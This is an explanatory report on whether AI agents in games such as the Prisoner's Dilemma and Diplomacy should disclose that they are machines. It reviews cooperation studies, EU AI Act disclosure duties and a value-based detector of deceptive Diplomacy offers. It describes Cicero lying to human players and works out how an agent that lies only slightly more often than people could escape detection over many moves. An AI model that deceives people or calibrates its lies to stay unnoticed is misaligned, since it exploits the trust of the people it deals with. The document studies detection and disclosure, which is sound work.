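Designers who hide an agent's identity usually argue that people treat known machines worse. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues measured this effect in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. About half played with a person and half with a bot that used a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told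 roughly half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite.

Bots that people took for human drew more cooperation than real people did, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the rounds while cooperation with the bots held steady. Telling people that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points and eliminated this advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but in the second and third rounds people cooperated less with a partner they believed was a bot, whatever it had done before. The researchers also told 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that people do better if they treat it as human, but this advice had no effect.

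The same algorithm played under both labels, so the loss came from what people believed about their partner. Later studies mostly found a similar effect. Dvorak and colleagues had 2,905 people play five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of another participant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperated 49% of the time when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding and 56% of the time when a person was. In a game that required trusting the partner with money, the figures were 62% and 74%. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a much smaller study, had 30 people play with agents labeled as a person, a rule-based program or a language model, and found that the label affected cooperation.

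Dvorak and colleagues found no such drop when people didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, even though they expected others to delegate decisions to ChatGPT. Their situation is closer to that of players on a website that says some opponents may be programs. A general notice may therefore put an agent at little disadvantage, but it also does little to change how people behave.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. The Japanese participants treated AI agents and people alike. Beliefs about who gets hurt seem to matter. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that people were considerably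 more generous to a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings.

### Conversation can remove the cost

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that people can cooperate as much with a machine as with a person, even when they know it is a machine, if it can talk to them. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, most of them against GPT-5.2. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without conversation, 84% when they could chat before the first round of each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. People who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, but that gap was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three of the seven games.

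Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, ran a larger experiment in which 1,152 participants exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. Participants who knew their partner was a language-model agent cooperated as much as they did with people, but only if the researchers had told the agent to balance its own interest with the common one. They cooperated less with agents told to be selfish or purely helpful. The main results were the same when the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an agent.

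These results weaken the case for hiding a machine's identity, but they may not carry over to Diplomacy. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma gain from cooperating, while a Diplomacy player can gain by joining others against the machine. In the nearest test, the 2024 games with Cicero, people knew that a program was playing and were less willing to follow its suggestions than other people's, yet Cicero still won most of the games. Nobody has run the same Diplomacy games with and without disclosure.

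Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with machines should decide whether machines may pass as human. Because a machine can't ask a particular person for permission without revealing itself, people would have to agree on a policy in advance, as orchestras did when they began to hold auditions behind a screen. The researchers leave open whether such a policy would be ethical. It would be harder to justify where conversation already keeps disclosure from reducing cooperation.

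### What people are told

Meta didn't tell Cicero's opponents that they had played with an AI until after the experiment. During the league, they had only webDiplomacy's general notice about AI research, which mentioned that some game modes include AI agents. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Brown and colleagues mention required disclosure of bots in commercial and political uses as one safeguard against manipulation.

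The European Union now requires disclosure much more broadly. Article 50 of its 2024 AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, providers of any AI system designed to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless the context makes it obvious. The duty applies whatever the system's risk class.

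An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, left this duty in place. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that the law took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also extended the deadline for systems already on the market to mark the content they generate as AI-made. That extension ended on December 2, 2026, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

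A company that offered a Cicero-like opponent to people in the EU today would therefore normally have to tell them about it. It is less clear how specific the disclosure would have to be in a seven-player game. In the no-press tournament with Diplodocus, people knew that one player was an agent but not which one, so the agent could still play anonymously, as Cicero's planner assumed.

### Recognizing a scheme

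People can know that they are dealing with a machine without knowing what it is trying to do. In a study by Wang and colleagues, participants knew that their partners were machines. They rated the agents told to act fairly as more trustworthy than people, although these agents sometimes broke their promises. People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, but the agents being compared had different instructions, so this doesn't show that breaking promises caused people to cooperate.

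People may even watch a known machine less closely. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of participants who chatted before every round cooperated with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15% of those playing with a person. With a person, the most common strategy was to copy the partner's last move. The AI rarely defected first, so participants had little reason to be wary. The researchers caution that with so few defections, these strategies are hard to tell apart. Still, a player who always cooperates would be easy to exploit if the machine changed its behavior.

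Human-like play makes a scheme harder to recognize because the agent's moves no longer look strange. Suppose an observer knows how people play (τ) and how the agent plays (π), and uses each move to judge which of them is playing. When it is the agent, the log odds in favor of the agent grow on average by the KL divergence, D_KL(π‖τ), per move. If the agent always takes an action that people take once in a million decisions, a single move multiplies those odds by a million.

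But an agent that breaks 10% of its promises where people break 5% differs from them by only about 0.02 nats per promise, so the observer would need about 145 promises, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1. Cicero sent each opponent about 22 messages per league game, so even if every message had been a promise, 145 promises would have taken more than six games. Players who couldn't see usernames had no way to combine what they learned from different games. The developers or the website could have done so, which put them in a much better position to notice a pattern.

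Humanlike manipulation may instead be easier to notice, because people have a lifetime of practice at reading human lies, while alien strategies violate their expectations. Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar play is hard to read. In Dharna and colleagues, the Diplomacy expert Markus Zijlstra recalls that Diplodocus often abandoned areas that people would consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to hold. An opponent who can't see the purpose of such a move can't easily tell whether it is a threat. Dvorak and colleagues also found that people who thought the AI's decisions were hard to predict lost more when playing with it.

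But predicting ordinary play is different from catching a lie. Players in the 2024 Diplomacy games missed most of the lies that people told one another, so experience with human lies may do little to protect them from an agent that lies as people do. A very strange agent would at least prompt them to be careful, though they might be just as suspicious of its honest moves. None of these studies compared how well people notice the same scheme from a human-like agent and from an alien one.

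### Detecting deceptive offers automatically

A program can instead ask who would gain if an offer turned out to be false. *Should I Trust You?* describes a detector that does this with Cicero's own value function. It first translates a Diplomacy message into a proposal, which consists of orders x̂ that the sender wants the recipient to give and orders ŷ that the sender promises in return. Let x be what the recipient would otherwise do, and y what the sender might do instead of keeping the promise. If u_r(x, y) and u_s(x, y) are the expected scores of the recipient and the sender, the detector calculates three quantities:

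- **Bait**, u_r(x̂, ŷ) − u_r(x, ŷ), is what the recipient gains by agreeing if the sender keeps the promise.
- **Switch**, u_r(x̂, ŷ) − u_r(x̂, y), is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks it.
- **Edge**, u_s(x̂, y) − u_s(x, y), is what the sender gains when the recipient goes along with the false offer.

A small network combines these numbers with a representation of the message's wording to predict whether the offer is deceptive. The researchers trained it on messages from the games in which Peskov and colleagues had players label their own lies, and tested it on 1,000 other messages from these games, 80 of them lies. For comparison, they gave the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 a summary of the board, the message and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders. In the table, precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the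 share of lies that were flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges the message directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Language model compares promised and predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Value-based detector | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Value-based detector with hand-corrected proposals | 96.0% | 30.0% |

When the language model judged messages directly, it flagged almost half of them, which would make its warnings useless in a game. The value-based detector flagged only 20 messages and was wrong about one. Its precision is uncertain because a few more errors would have lowered it a lot. The baseline language model is small and dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well current models would do.

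In a second test, on a large collection of games that Meta provided, the detector's precision fell to 72.7%, compared with 28.2% for the language model that compared orders. Reviewers checked each flagged message against the sender's final orders, so they could identify broken promises but not insincere promises that the sender happened to keep. Nobody labeled the messages that the detector didn't flag, so its recall in this test is unknown.

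The detector's main weakness is that it needs an explicit proposal. Of the 61 lies it missed in the first test, 41 contained no proposal it could analyze. It would probably have missed Cicero's worst falsehoods too. Cicero promised to defend England in the North Sea without asking England to do anything, and its excuse about its girlfriend had nothing to do with moves.

The detector has an advantage over a player's intuition because it relies largely on incentives, which are the same whether the sender is a person, a human-like agent or an agent that plays unlike a human. The researchers want the detector's warnings to make players stop and question suspicious offers, but they have not yet tested this in live games. Players might also learn to trust every message without a warning, although the detector misses about three lies in four.
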